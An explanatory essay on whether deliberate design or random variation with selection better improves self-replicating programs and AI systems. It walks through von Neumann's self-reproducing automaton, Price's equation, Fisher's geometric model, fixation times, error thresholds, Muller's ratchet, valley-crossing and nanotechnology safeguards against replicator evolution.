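# Can design beat random variation? Engineering and evolutionary search as ways of improving self-replicating AI systems

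## What is being compared: design, blind variation and selection in things that copy themselves

A self-replicating system, or replicator, is anything that makes copies of itself that can also make copies. Bacteria and computer viruses do this, and recently so have some AI systems. A replicator's fitness is the average number of working copies it leaves or, if someone rations computing power, the share of resources its descendants receive. Replicators can improve over generations in two ways. In biological evolution, copies vary at random and the better variants leave more copies. In engineering, someone works out an improvement and builds it. For most of the history of life, only the random way existed. Software can be improved in both ways from the start, and a program that is good enough at writing programs could engineer its own improvements. Which way would produce better self-replicating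 AI systems, and would some mixture of the two work better than either alone?

The owner of a self-copying program with 1,000 running copies could try to make it copy faster in two ways. One is to let a random character of the code change occasionally during copying. Most changes will do nothing or do damage, but once in a long while one will shorten the copying routine, and the descendants of that copy will slowly outnumber the rest. The other is to have an engineer look at the program. The engineer might notice that it compresses the same file twice, delete one of the compressions and send the new version to all 1,000 machines by the evening. The engineer is much faster in this example, but has to understand why the program is slow, which random edits don't require.

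### A machine that builds from a description

Neither method can improve a self-replicating system unless an edit survives copying. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the requirements for this in the late 1940s. His 1948 talk *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* outlines them, and his lectures of December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), give a fuller account.

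He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts such as girders, switches and welding tools. There seemed to be an obstacle. A machine that builds another must apparently contain a full plan of it, plus the equipment to carry the plan out, so the offspring ought always to be simpler than the parent. Organisms plainly escape this. Von Neumann's way out was to keep the plan as a separate object, a long chain of parts that encodes the building steps much as a punched tape would. (Why not have the machine inspect itself? Because its parts connect in every direction, and it is hard even to keep track of which ones the inspection has covered. A chain is easy to copy.)

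The machine itself has three parts. The constructor, A, builds whatever a description specifies, using up the description in the process. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. The control unit, C, switches the other two on in the right order. To reproduce, the machine starts with a description of A + B + C attached to it. The control unit first has the copier duplicate the description, which leaves two. The constructor then uses up one of them to build a new A + B + C. Finally, the control unit attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases them together. If the copier makes three descriptions instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

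In von Neumann's self-replicating machine, the constructor follows the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find the same structure in a "quine", a program that prints its own source code by filling in a template of that code with the template itself. An ordinary program file is also used in both ways, since the processor executes it and a copying routine duplicates it without executing it. It is a less pure case because the operating system supplies much of the equipment that von Neumann's machine has to contain.

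This double use explains which errors pass to the offspring. Damage to the parent's body may stop it reproducing, as when the control unit breaks and the other parts never start. If the parent can still reproduce, its offspring do not inherit the damage, because the constructor builds them from the description, not from the parent's body. An error in the description gives the offspring both an altered body and a copy of the altered description, so its own offspring will have both.

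The effect of an error depends on where it lies in the description. An error in the passages for A, B or C normally makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann therefore considered a machine with an extra device, D, which plays no part in copying. An error in the passage for D gives a machine that still reproduces but makes a slightly different device. He thought random errors would be lethal "as a rule", with errors in the passage for D as the exception. He also suggested defining self-reproduction to include the ability to pass on errors, since otherwise a growing crystal would qualify. An engineer's edit to the description is inherited in the same way as a random error.

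### Three requirements and an equation

Evolution by natural selection requires copying, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in fitness that depend on that variation. The usual source for this list is *The units of selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which takes copying for granted and names variation, differential fitness and the inheritance of fitness. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one, then offers two replacements. The variation need not be random. A population in which an engineer designed every variant still meets the requirements, provided that the variants leave different numbers of copies. But if an engineer makes the same edit to 1,000 identical copies, there is no variation for selection to act on.

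George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory, found a way of keeping the accounts. His equation splits any change in the average of a trait, from parents to offspring, into two parts. In a slightly trimmed version of the notation in Gardner (2020), *Price's equation made clear*, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $w$ is relative fitness, a parent's number of copies divided by the population's average number. $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring. The covariance, or selection term, is the change in the average that occurs because some parents leave more copies than others. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation, or transmission term, is the change that occurs because offspring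 differ from their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 copies are of a plain type that leaves 2 copies each, and 200 are of a fast type that leaves 3. If the trait is fitness itself, its average is 2.2. If all copying is exact, the next generation has 1,600 plain copies and 600 fast ones. The fast type's share rises from 20% to about 27%, and average fitness rises to about 2.27. That gain of 0.07 is the selection term. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that when the trait is fitness, this term equals the variance in fitness divided by its mean (here 0.16/2.2), so it can never be negative. With exact copying, the average keeps rising towards 3 but cannot pass it, because selection alone cannot reach a fitness that no copy has.

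If copying introduces a random edit into one offspring in ten, of either type, and the average edit makes its carrier produce one fewer copy, the transmission term becomes −0.10. (An offspring counts here if it runs, even if it is sterile.) Average fitness then falls from 2.2 to about 2.17, although the selection term has not changed. If the same one in ten instead carries an engineer's edit that makes it produce one more copy, the term becomes +0.10 and average fitness rises to about 2.37. The engineer can also put the edit in every offspring, which raises the term to +1. But a bad edit in every offspring that makes each produce one fewer copy does ten times the damage of the random edits.

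The minus sign for random edits was an assumption, but a fairly safe one. Harris gives the standard view that most biological mutations lower fitness, and adds that nearly all possible programs crash or loop forever. That does not prove that every small change to a working program is harmful, but it suggests that a random change probably is.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) puts the average transmission term in genetics at about zero. This is mostly compatible with mutations lowering fitness on average. Mutations arise without regard to function, so they may not push a trait like body length in either direction, but they tend to lower fitness because a working thing has more ways to get worse than to get better. Nettle is mainly interested in cases where the term is large. Darwin explained good design in organisms by the selection term. Lamarck,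 who thought that organisms change in the direction of their needs, relied on the transmission term, and human engineering also improves things through that term.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether selection or changes made during copying are driving a trend. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified whatever they heard. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs got simpler anyway. The curves for song complexity look almost identical in all three runs. Likewise, if a line of programs improves with every version, that is not evidence that selection caused the improvement.

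The equation is an identity, true by the definition of its terms, so it makes no predictions. It also covers only one generation at a time. A negative transmission term today therefore does not show that random edits are harmful in the long run. Blind variation lowers fitness now but supplies variance that selection may use later. Among the damaged offspring there may be one with a fitness of 4, and a population without an engineer has no other way to exceed 3.

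The harm from copying errors also persists. Suppose that these errors introduce a particular fault at a rate μ, and that the fault reduces its carriers' fitness by a fraction s. In a population of asexual copies, new faults appear as fast as selection removes them when a share q = μ/s of the population carries the fault. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) derives this classic result from Price's equation. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a 10% reduction in fitness, about 10 of every 1,000 copies will have the fault at any time, indefinitely.

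### Where variants come from, and what decides which survive

"Evolution" and "engineering" each combine a source of variants with a way of choosing among them, and the two can easily be separated. Variation is blind when changes arise without regard to whether they help, and directed when something with information about what is likely to help proposes them. Design is directed variation in which the designer uses a model of how the system works to choose a change before anyone builds it. For example, programmers direct variation when they keep trying edits to a compression routine because the last few gains came from there, and they design when they calculate that removing a compression step will halve the copying time.

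The environment can select among variants, and so can a breeder or a simulation that ranks candidates before any of them exists. Dog breeding combines blind variation with deliberate selection. When an engineer designs ten versions of the program and lets them compete for machines, the variation is deliberate and the environment does the selecting.

*Engineering is evolution* (Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, 2024) puts all such methods on one spectrum, according to how many variants a method tests at once and how many rounds it runs. Methods that draw on more knowledge need fewer trials. The paper's example is a promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. Finding the best promoter by pure trial and error would mean searching roughly 10^60 sequences. Someone with complete knowledge would need to test only one sequence, in one round. Between these extremes, a biologist might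 randomise only a small region known to matter, screen hundreds or thousands of variants per round, or train a model on past measurements to suggest the next batch.

How useful that knowledge is depends on how rare good variants are. About 10% of random DNA sequences 100 letters long show some promoter activity, so someone who needs only a weak promoter can do without it. The title *Engineering is evolution* does seem to go too far. The oracle's method has one variant and one round, so it involves no selection, and a word that covers both that method and bacteria in a flask is not very informative. But the methods between those extremes do combine design with variation and selection.

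Suppose an engineer generates 20 random edits, tries them all in a simulation and installs the best. This is design by the definition above, even though the edits were random, because the engineer used a model to pick the change before building it. In Price's equation, the gain appears in the transmission term, because the 19 rejected versions never ran as copies and so were never part of the population. Frank describes the biological counterpart, in which selection among gene copies inside an individual counts as biased transmission when the individual is the unit of accounting. The difference between design and evolution is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much knowledge goes into the proposals and how much of the sorting happens before release.

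### Better at copying, better at the job

Fitness is measured by the number of copies a replicator makes, or by the resources that go to its descendants, so a fitter replicator is not necessarily more useful. Frank describes how, in some yeasts, shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than full ones (mitochondria supply the cell's energy and carry their own DNA). The shortened genomes can spread inside the cell even though they lower the yeast's fitness.

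Von Neumann's machine has the same weak spot. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on mid-20th-century self-reproducing machines, he wanted self-reproduction as a means to complex automata that could solve real problems. In his scheme, the extra device D would do this useful work. But D takes parts and time to build, so a variant whose description has lost the instructions for D should copy faster. Similarly, if the 1,000 programs also sort their owner's mail, the quickest way to speed up copying may be to stop sorting mail. Unsupervised random edits could well produce that change, and an engineer could find it too but would know to reject it.

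Whoever controls selection can try to tie fitness to usefulness. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, so the programs they reward are the fittest. But people can still reward programs that don't benefit them.

### Drift, and drift on purpose

Drift is change by chance, rather than by selection, in a population or a lineage (a replicator and all its descendants). Biologists agree that drift involves chance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* reports that even the definition of drift has become controversial. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes one camp that treats selection and drift as separate processes, "discriminate sampling" and "indiscriminate sampling", and another that treats them as aspects of a single process.

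If a power cut shuts down 50 of the machines running the 1,000 programs, regardless of what code they run, the share of the fast type will shift a little, but not because of the code. Gardner excludes such chance effects from the selection term by defining fitness there as expected fitness.

Small populations drift far more than large ones. If chance alone decided which copies left descendants, a type with a 20% share would typically gain or lose about 1.3 percentage points per generation in a population of 1,000. In a population of 10, it would typically move by about 13 points, and it would have about an 11% chance of vanishing in a single generation, however good its code was. Copying errors that accumulate in a single lineage without selection to remove them are also drift.

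Controlled drift is random change that someone allows on purpose, within limits on its rate, its location or the number of copies it affects. Randomising only one small region of a promoter limits the location. Confining random edits to the passage that describes von Neumann's device D would do the same, and edits there cannot break the copying.

The owner can just as easily limit how many programs are edited. If random edits are permitted in only 50 of the 1,000 programs, drawn from both types in proportion, the transmission term for the whole population shrinks from −0.10 to −0.005, against a selection term of +0.07. This assumes, as in the earlier example, that one offspring in ten carries an edit and that the average edit reduces the number of copies a program makes by one. With a loss this small, the owner can let random edits continue in the 50 programs for quite a while, though the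 calculation doesn't show whether any of the edits will be improvements.

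## 1927 to 2004: how fast blind variation can improve a replicator

Random edits are worth allowing only if some of them are improvements. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a geometric model for calculating the probability that a random mutation is an improvement. He described an organism by n independent traits, so that every possible design is a point in n-dimensional space, and assumed that one point is the best design. Fitness depends only on the distance from that point, and a mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction. For a self-copying program, the traits might be the size of its memory buffer, the number of times it retries a failed transfer, and thousands of other settings.

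### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose the current design is at a distance z from the best one. A change moves it a distance r, at an angle θ to the straight line towards the best design. By the law of cosines, the new distance d satisfies

$$d^2 = z^2 + r^2 - 2zr\cos\theta$$

The change helps if d is smaller than z, which requires

$$\cos\theta > \frac{r}{2z}$$

The cosine measures how well the change is aligned. It is 1 if the change points straight at the best design, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points directly away. A change at right angles always does a little harm, and a larger change must be better aligned to be an improvement. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) states that a mutation is beneficial only if its relative beneficial effect exceeds its total effect divided by twice the distance to the optimum.

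In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to right angles. The squared cosines of the angles between a direction and the n axes add up to 1, so on average each is 1/n. A typical random change therefore has an alignment of about 1/√n, as often away from the best design as towards it. For large n the alignments follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, so the chance that a random change helps is about

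$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give Fisher's result in an equivalent form.

A change whose size is 10% of the distance to the best design helps if its alignment is above 0.05. With 100 traits, a typical random alignment is 0.1, and about 31% of these changes help. With 10,000 traits, a typical alignment is 0.01, so 0.05 is five standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 in 10 million changes help. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must come in small steps. If the changes are 100 times smaller, about 48% of them help even with 10,000 traits, but each improves the design very little.

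The model is also consistent with the assumption that random edits lower fitness on average. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version in which performance is minus half the squared distance from the optimum. A change of size r then lowers performance by r²/2 on average, regardless of the number of traits. With more traits, the effects vary less around that average, so fewer changes improve performance.

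*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* reports an experiment that gives the model some support. It followed bacteria whose protein-building machinery had defects of differing severity. Populations from the three least fit founders gained 5, 10 and 12 mutations in that machinery, and populations from the other three gained none. This is roughly what one would expect if designs far from the optimum have more helpful changes available.

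Fisher worked out the chance that a mutation of a given size helps but, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, did not discuss how likely each size is. This omission matters for programs, because changing one character can disable a program completely. If small edits to the code rarely make small changes to what the program does, the 48% figure will rarely apply.

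A designer needs little knowledge to do better than this. For a change of a given size, the designer's guess must have an alignment above r/(2z), which is 0.05 in the example. That corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, almost a right angle. With 10,000 traits, random changes typically have an alignment of 0.01, so a designer whose guesses have an alignment of 0.1 is ten times better aimed.

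The advantage in speed is larger than that. With alignment c, the best size for a change is cz, and each change of that size shrinks the remaining distance by a fraction of about c²/2. Halving the distance therefore takes about 1.4/c² changes. That is about 140 for the designer and about 14,000 for someone whose changes are all as well aligned as a typical lucky random one. The blind searcher must also discard the unlucky half. So a designer who knows the right direction only vaguely can be 100 times faster, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of traits if the quality of the guesses stays the same. That quality may fall, though, because complicated systems are harder to understand.

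Later work confirmed that complex organisms adapt more slowly, a "cost of complexity" that *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum* reviews. The paper also finds that the standard conclusion that more complex organisms take smaller steps depends on a fixed optimum. When the optimum moves, they take larger steps.

### From one copy to the whole population

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears. It starts in a single copy, which may leave no offspring through bad luck. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. Suppose that ordinary copies leave one offspring on average, carriers of the mutation leave 1 + s, and the actual numbers vary at random around these averages (following a Poisson distribution). Let p be the chance that a new mutant's descendants survive in the long run. They die out only if the lineages of all its offspring die out, which means that

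$$1 - p = e^{-(1+s)p}$$

For small s, the solution is p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. On average, about 17 such mutations must arise before one spreads. More generally, p is roughly 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so a mutation is more likely to spread when chance has less effect on copying.

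This changes Fisher's conclusion about small steps, because chance eliminates nearly all of the smallest changes even though they are the most likely to help. As Hwang and colleagues recount, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura and later the biologist H. Allen Orr concluded that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. If a mutation's advantage is proportional to its size, the best compromise is a change of about 1.5z/√n. That is 15% of the distance to the optimum with 100 traits and 1.5% with 10,000.

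A mutation that escapes early loss still takes a long time to spread. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s. It has to go from about 1 in N to about N to 1, where N is the population size, which takes about

$$T = \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. For an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. The 1,000 self-copying programs would need about 460 generations to replace the old version, against a single evening for their owner.

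Evolution can make more than one improvement every 768 generations, because several mutations can spread at the same time. Moura de Sousa, Alpedrinha and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model*, simulated asexual populations in which helpful mutations compete, as they do in laboratory microbes. Groups of mutations in the same lineage can take over the population together, but helpful mutations in different lineages hinder each other's spread. If one of the 1,000 programs gains a faster compression routine and another gains a faster search for free machines, neither lineage can acquire the other's improvement, and one will probably eliminate the other.

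### How many bits per generation?

Several people have tried to turn these observations into a general speed limit. Haldane argued in 1957 that a new gene can replace an old one only if carriers of the old one fail to reproduce. In a population of N asexual copies, these failures total N ln N, whatever the advantage s. For N = 100,000, that is 11.5 times the population size. A larger advantage only concentrates the failures into fewer generations. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay that disputes such limits, explains Haldane's reasoning through the difficulty breeders have selecting for all the desired qualities at once.

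Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted the cost into information. He measured information by how improbable a genetic constitution would be by chance. If selection takes a variant from 1 copy in 100,000 to every copy, it has produced an outcome with a chance of 1 in 100,000, a gain of log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the cost of the replacements. His estimate of that cost, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that higher animals had gained something like 10^8 bits, or about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian.

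The physicist Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a later postscript. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) puts the long-term maximum at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is now the number of offspring per mating pair. If each pair has 16 offspring and two survive, the species can gain at most 3 bits per generation. Worden expects the real rate to be much lower. In his example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design information and raises fitness by 20%. No individual will have all 40 bits by luck, so the organ has to evolve in, say, ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. This estimate doesn't include the time needed for the right variants to arise.

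Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate from this limit how much useful information a genome can hold. He assumed that when copying errors and selection are in balance, each harmful mutation causes one death, however mild it is, because milder mutations spread to more carriers before they kill anyone. Mammals make about one copying error per 10^8 DNA bases per generation. He argued that if selection can supply only about 1 bit per generation, it cannot protect more than about 10^8 bases. At 2 bits per base, everything meaningful in human DNA would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

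Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it didn't give the result he expected. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and reported that how much information a population could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation, though he still believed that evolution gains only about one bit per generation.

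A summary on the forum LessWrong explains what went wrong. Removing one mutation may take one death, but the same death can remove many others. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M mutations, so eliminating the worse half removes many mutations at once. With an error rate of 10^-8, perfect selection of this kind could in principle protect around 10^16 bases, while the human genome has about 3 billion.

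The physicist David MacKay had found the same effect in 1999, in a model where fitness is the number of "good" bits in a genome of G bits. In a random population, this number varies between individuals by an amount of order √G. If only the better half reproduce, the average rises by an amount of the same order. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes, then creates new variation around the higher average, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Without recombination, the gain is only about 1 bit per generation. For a 1-megabyte program (8 million bits), √G is about 2,800.

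Worden calls the assumption that good bits simply add up absurd. How well a protein works is not a sum over the letters of its gene, and if one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain fails. His claim that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms is a weaker objection than it looks, because MacKay's selection depends only on how individuals rank, and ranking them by a product of positive terms is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Worden's stronger objection is that the parts of a complex organ must fit together, so a change that is good in one individual may be bad in another. Programs have this problem too, since splicing a routine from one program into another is likely to fail if the second program stores its data differently.

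The two sides also use different measures. Worden counts information expressed in an organism's observable traits, and MacKay counts correct bits in its genome. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, developed a common framework that measures information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what mutation and drift alone would produce. They proved that, for asexual copies, the gain per generation is at most N × C, where N is the population size and C is a measure of variation in fitness. With 800 programs that leave 2 copies each and 200 that leave 3 each, C is about 0.022 bits, so the limit is about 22 bits per generation. For sexual reproduction with selection on both parents, the limit doubles.

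Hledík and colleagues show that one bit per generation is not a general law. They find that weak selection can gain up to N bits for each unit of C, whereas very strong selection gains as little as one. Most of the effect of strong selection is to make the population change quickly, which adds nothing to the information the population finally holds. Kimura and Worden calculated much stricter limits because they ignored chance.

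But ordinary self-copying programs are unlikely to gain thousands of bits per generation, because most of the favorable results depend on recombination, which these programs lack. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Watkins that organisms without recombination cannot maintain more than about ln(N)/μ bits, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate, however strong selection is. For 100,000 copies and an error rate of one in a million, that is about 1.4 megabytes.

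None of these limits applies to a designer, because a designer's edits enter Price's equation through the transmission term, not through differences in reproduction. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticizes both Worden and MacKay for ignoring genetic engineering and cultural inheritance. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of companies, where people design features that take hundreds of bits to specify and bankruptcy adds only a few more bits by eliminating the failures.

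### When copying errors win

The chemist Manfred Eigen found a stricter condition in 1971, while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved any information at all. Suppose a replicator has a description of L characters, and each character has a chance u of being wrong in the copy. Its copy fidelity, the share of offspring that are exact copies, is

$$Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

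Let the best type produce σ times as many offspring as the average of its competitors. Only a share Q of these offspring are also of the best type, so it keeps its place only if σQ is greater than 1. This means that

$$L < \frac{\ln\sigma}{u}$$

Beyond this length, known as the error threshold, the best type disappears even though it is still the best at reproducing. Its exact copies are too rare. With one error per million characters and a type that reproduces twice as fast as the rest, the maximum is about 690,000 characters. Making it 20 times as fast raises the maximum only to about 3 million, because of the logarithm, but reducing the error rate by a factor of ten raises it to 6.9 million. Long descriptions need accurate copying, and great superiority is a poor substitute. (L should count only the characters where a change does damage, so a program with a lot of unused code can be longer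 than this.)

This was a serious problem for early life, since accurate copying needs molecular machinery, and encoding that machinery takes a long genome. Software can avoid the problem with error-correcting codes, which store extra characters so that a computer can detect and repair damage. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that von Neumann had shown how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts in this way, and that the general method had apparently never evolved in biology. He also noted that a code that is too good suppresses beneficial mutations as well.

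A population can deteriorate even when its copying is accurate enough to satisfy Eigen's condition, through a process the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. Suppose harmful mutations arise at an average rate U per copy, and each lowers fitness by a fraction s. In a large asexual population, the share of copies with no harmful mutations settles at e^(−U/s), as John Haigh showed in 1978. If U is 0.1 and s is 2%, the share is 0.67%, or about 7 of 1,000 programs. Sooner or later, by bad luck, none of the seven will leave offspring free of harmful mutations. The best programs then have one harmful mutation each, and because there are again only about seven of them, they too are eventually lost, leaving the best with two.

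Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, because it turns in only one direction unless a mutation reverses an earlier one. A population of 100,000 would have about 670 clean copies, so it would lose them much more slowly. Sexual organisms can rebuild a clean genome by combining the undamaged parts of two parents. The owner of the programs can restore a clean copy more easily, by keeping a backup of the original and reinstalling it now and then. The accumulated damage is then temporary, and the owner can tolerate a higher rate of random edits than an organism could.

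### Crossing valleys by chance

So far, chance has only done harm, but Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, argued in the early 1930s that it can also help a population reach better designs that selection alone cannot reach. He pictured fitness as height on a landscape, with a population climbing whichever hill it starts on. Selection holds the population at the top of a small hill, because every small change leads down. To reach a higher hill, the population has to cross a fitness valley of worse designs. Wright proposed that a species divided into many small groups could do this. Drift would carry one group into a valley, selection would take it up the other side, and its successful members would then spread to the other groups.

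Fisher disagreed. He thought most species were too numerous for drift to matter much, and he doubted that there were many true peaks where a population could get stuck. In a landscape with n dimensions, a level point is a peak only if it is a maximum in every dimension. In a 1931 letter to Wright, Fisher guessed that only about one in 2^n level points would qualify. At most level points, some direction would still lead upwards, and the population could go around the valley.

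Fisher's own model turns out to have more peaks than this suggests. Suppose the ideal memory buffer for a program is 10 megabytes. The program starts with none, and only two edits are available, which add 7 and 8 megabytes. A lineage that acquires the first edit has a buffer of 7. A buffer of 8 would be better, but to get there the lineage must go back to 0 or add the second edit and overshoot to 15, and both are worse than 7. It is stuck on a local peak although there is only one trait and one ideal value. Hwang and colleagues studied the general case, with every combination of L random mutations, and found that the number of peaks grows exponentially with L. Peaks can be a tiny fraction of all designs, as Fisher thought, and still be numerous enough to trap a population. (An engineer would of course just set the buffer to 10.)

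Whether drift can carry a population into a valley depends mainly on the population's size. Kimura's formula for the chance that a single mutant with a disadvantage δ takes over a population of N copies is

$$\frac{e^{2\delta}-1}{e^{2N\delta}-1}$$

A mutation with a 5% disadvantage has about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population when the population is 10, compared with 10% for a neutral mutation. In a population of 100 the chance is about 5 in a million, and in a population of 1,000 it is effectively zero. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) notes that when mutations are rare and their effects small, the outcome depends on the product of population size and fitness difference. Drift can overcome selection when that product is around 1 or less.

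Large populations have another way across. Even though a harmful mutation never takes over, a few copies of it are always present. Each new one leaves a line of descendants that includes about 1/δ copies in total before it dies out. If one of those copies happens to acquire the second mutation needed, the result is a double mutant on the far side of the valley, which can spread through the population directly. The majority never has to pass through the worse design. With mutation rates μ₁ and μ₂ for the two steps and an advantage s for the double mutant, successful crossings occur at a rate of about

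$$N\mu_1 \times \frac{\mu_2}{\delta} \times 2s$$

per generation. Yoh Iwasa, Franziska Michor and Martin Nowak analysed such "stochastic tunnels" in 2004. The table gives the average wait when the intermediate design is 5% worse, the final design is 3% better, and each mutation has a chance of one in a million per copy.

| Population | Main route across the valley | Average wait, in generations |
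|---|---|---|
| 10 copies | Drift | 3.5 million |
| 1,000 copies | Double mutant | 830 million |
| 100,000 copies | Double mutant | 8.3 million |
| 100 million copies | Double mutant | 8,300 |
| 10,000 isolated groups of 10 copies | Drift | 12,000, until the first group crosses |

Medium-sized populations do worst, because they are too large for drift to help much and too small to produce double mutants often. Applying Wright's idea by dividing 100,000 copies into isolated groups of 10 shortens the wait by a factor of about 700.

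A valley is much easier to cross if the intermediate design is exactly as good as the original. A line of descendants can then last far longer, and the chance that a new mutant eventually leads to a successful double mutant rises to about 2√(μ₂s). The undivided population of 100,000 would need about 29,000 generations instead of 8.3 million.

In Wright's scheme, drift in small groups also spreads harmful mutations that aren't steps toward a better design. If the program has 1,000 other characters where an edit lowers fitness by 5%, then by the time the first group has crossed the valley, an average group will have picked up about seven of these faults. Together they lower its fitness by about 30%, while crossing the valley raises fitness by 3%. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* describes the long-run outcome in Fisher's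 model, where the population settles some way short of the best design because the gains from helpful mutations only balance the losses from harmful ones that drift has spread. Migration between the groups would remove some of the damage, but it would also make it harder for a group to keep a worse design long enough to cross.

An owner who can choose where edits occur can avoid most of these faults. Suppose random edits are possible only in one module, which contains the two useful characters and 20 others where an edit causes a 5% loss. The first crossing still comes after about 12,000 generations, but by then an average group has picked up only about 0.14 faults instead of seven. The owner has to guess which module is worth varying, but doesn't have to know which edits will work.

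## 1986 to 2008: the case for designed replicators that do not evolve

Random edits do much less damage if the owner confines them to one module. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who hoped to build molecular machines wanted no random edits at all. The engineer Eric Drexler started the discussion with *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described assemblers, microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Such machines might multiply out of control, so Drexler also discussed safeguards. Nobody had built an assembler, and the debate that followed was about principles.

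*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two nanotechnology researchers, calls the ability to evolve undesirable in replicators meant for manufacturing and advises designers to suppress it. Merkle had suggested in 1989 that artificial replicators should not have sex, because exchanging genes greatly helps organisms evolve. Both researchers helped draft guidelines for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines, which the survey reproduces, discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious".

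All this was for safety, not performance. Freitas and Merkle even thought that unrestrained evolvable hardware would probably develop capabilities faster than "centrally-planned machinery", though they give no calculation. Their claim is most plausible when thousands of machines can try changes at once and the planners are few and slow. But in Fisher's model, a designer with only a vague idea of the right direction can be 100 times faster than blind search, so Freitas and Merkle probably underrated the planners.

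### Keeping errors out of the offspring

The safeguards aim to remove the inherited variation that evolution needs. If every copy is exact, selection can only spread the best type already present.

The most direct method is to prevent copying errors. Suppose a program has a million characters and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in a copy. About 63% of copies will then contain an error. If the program stores its description three times and takes a majority vote on each character whenever it copies itself, an error gets through only when two of the three versions are wrong at the same place. This reduces the share of copies with an error to about 3 in a million, or about 1 in 100 billion with five versions.

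Engineers have codes that correct errors more efficiently than storing everything several times. In *Hardware Error Checking*, an online forum post, Schneider (1991) cited a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that suitable coding can make errors as rare as anyone wants. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, consider such codes for self-replicating machines on the Moon and note that the overhead of error correction grows linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. Since the rate never reaches zero, they suspect that the codes would slow evolution without stopping it. For 1,000 programs with five versions each, though, an altered copy would appear about once in 100 million generations, which is rare enough for their owner to reasonably ignore.

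Designers can also stop altered copies from reproducing. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a replicator could recalculate a checksum, a short number computed from its whole description, and halt construction or even destroy itself if the result is wrong. A good 32-bit checksum would miss a random change about once in 4 billion times. The weak point is the checking routine. If damage disables it, the rest of the replicator may still work, and its descendants can vary.

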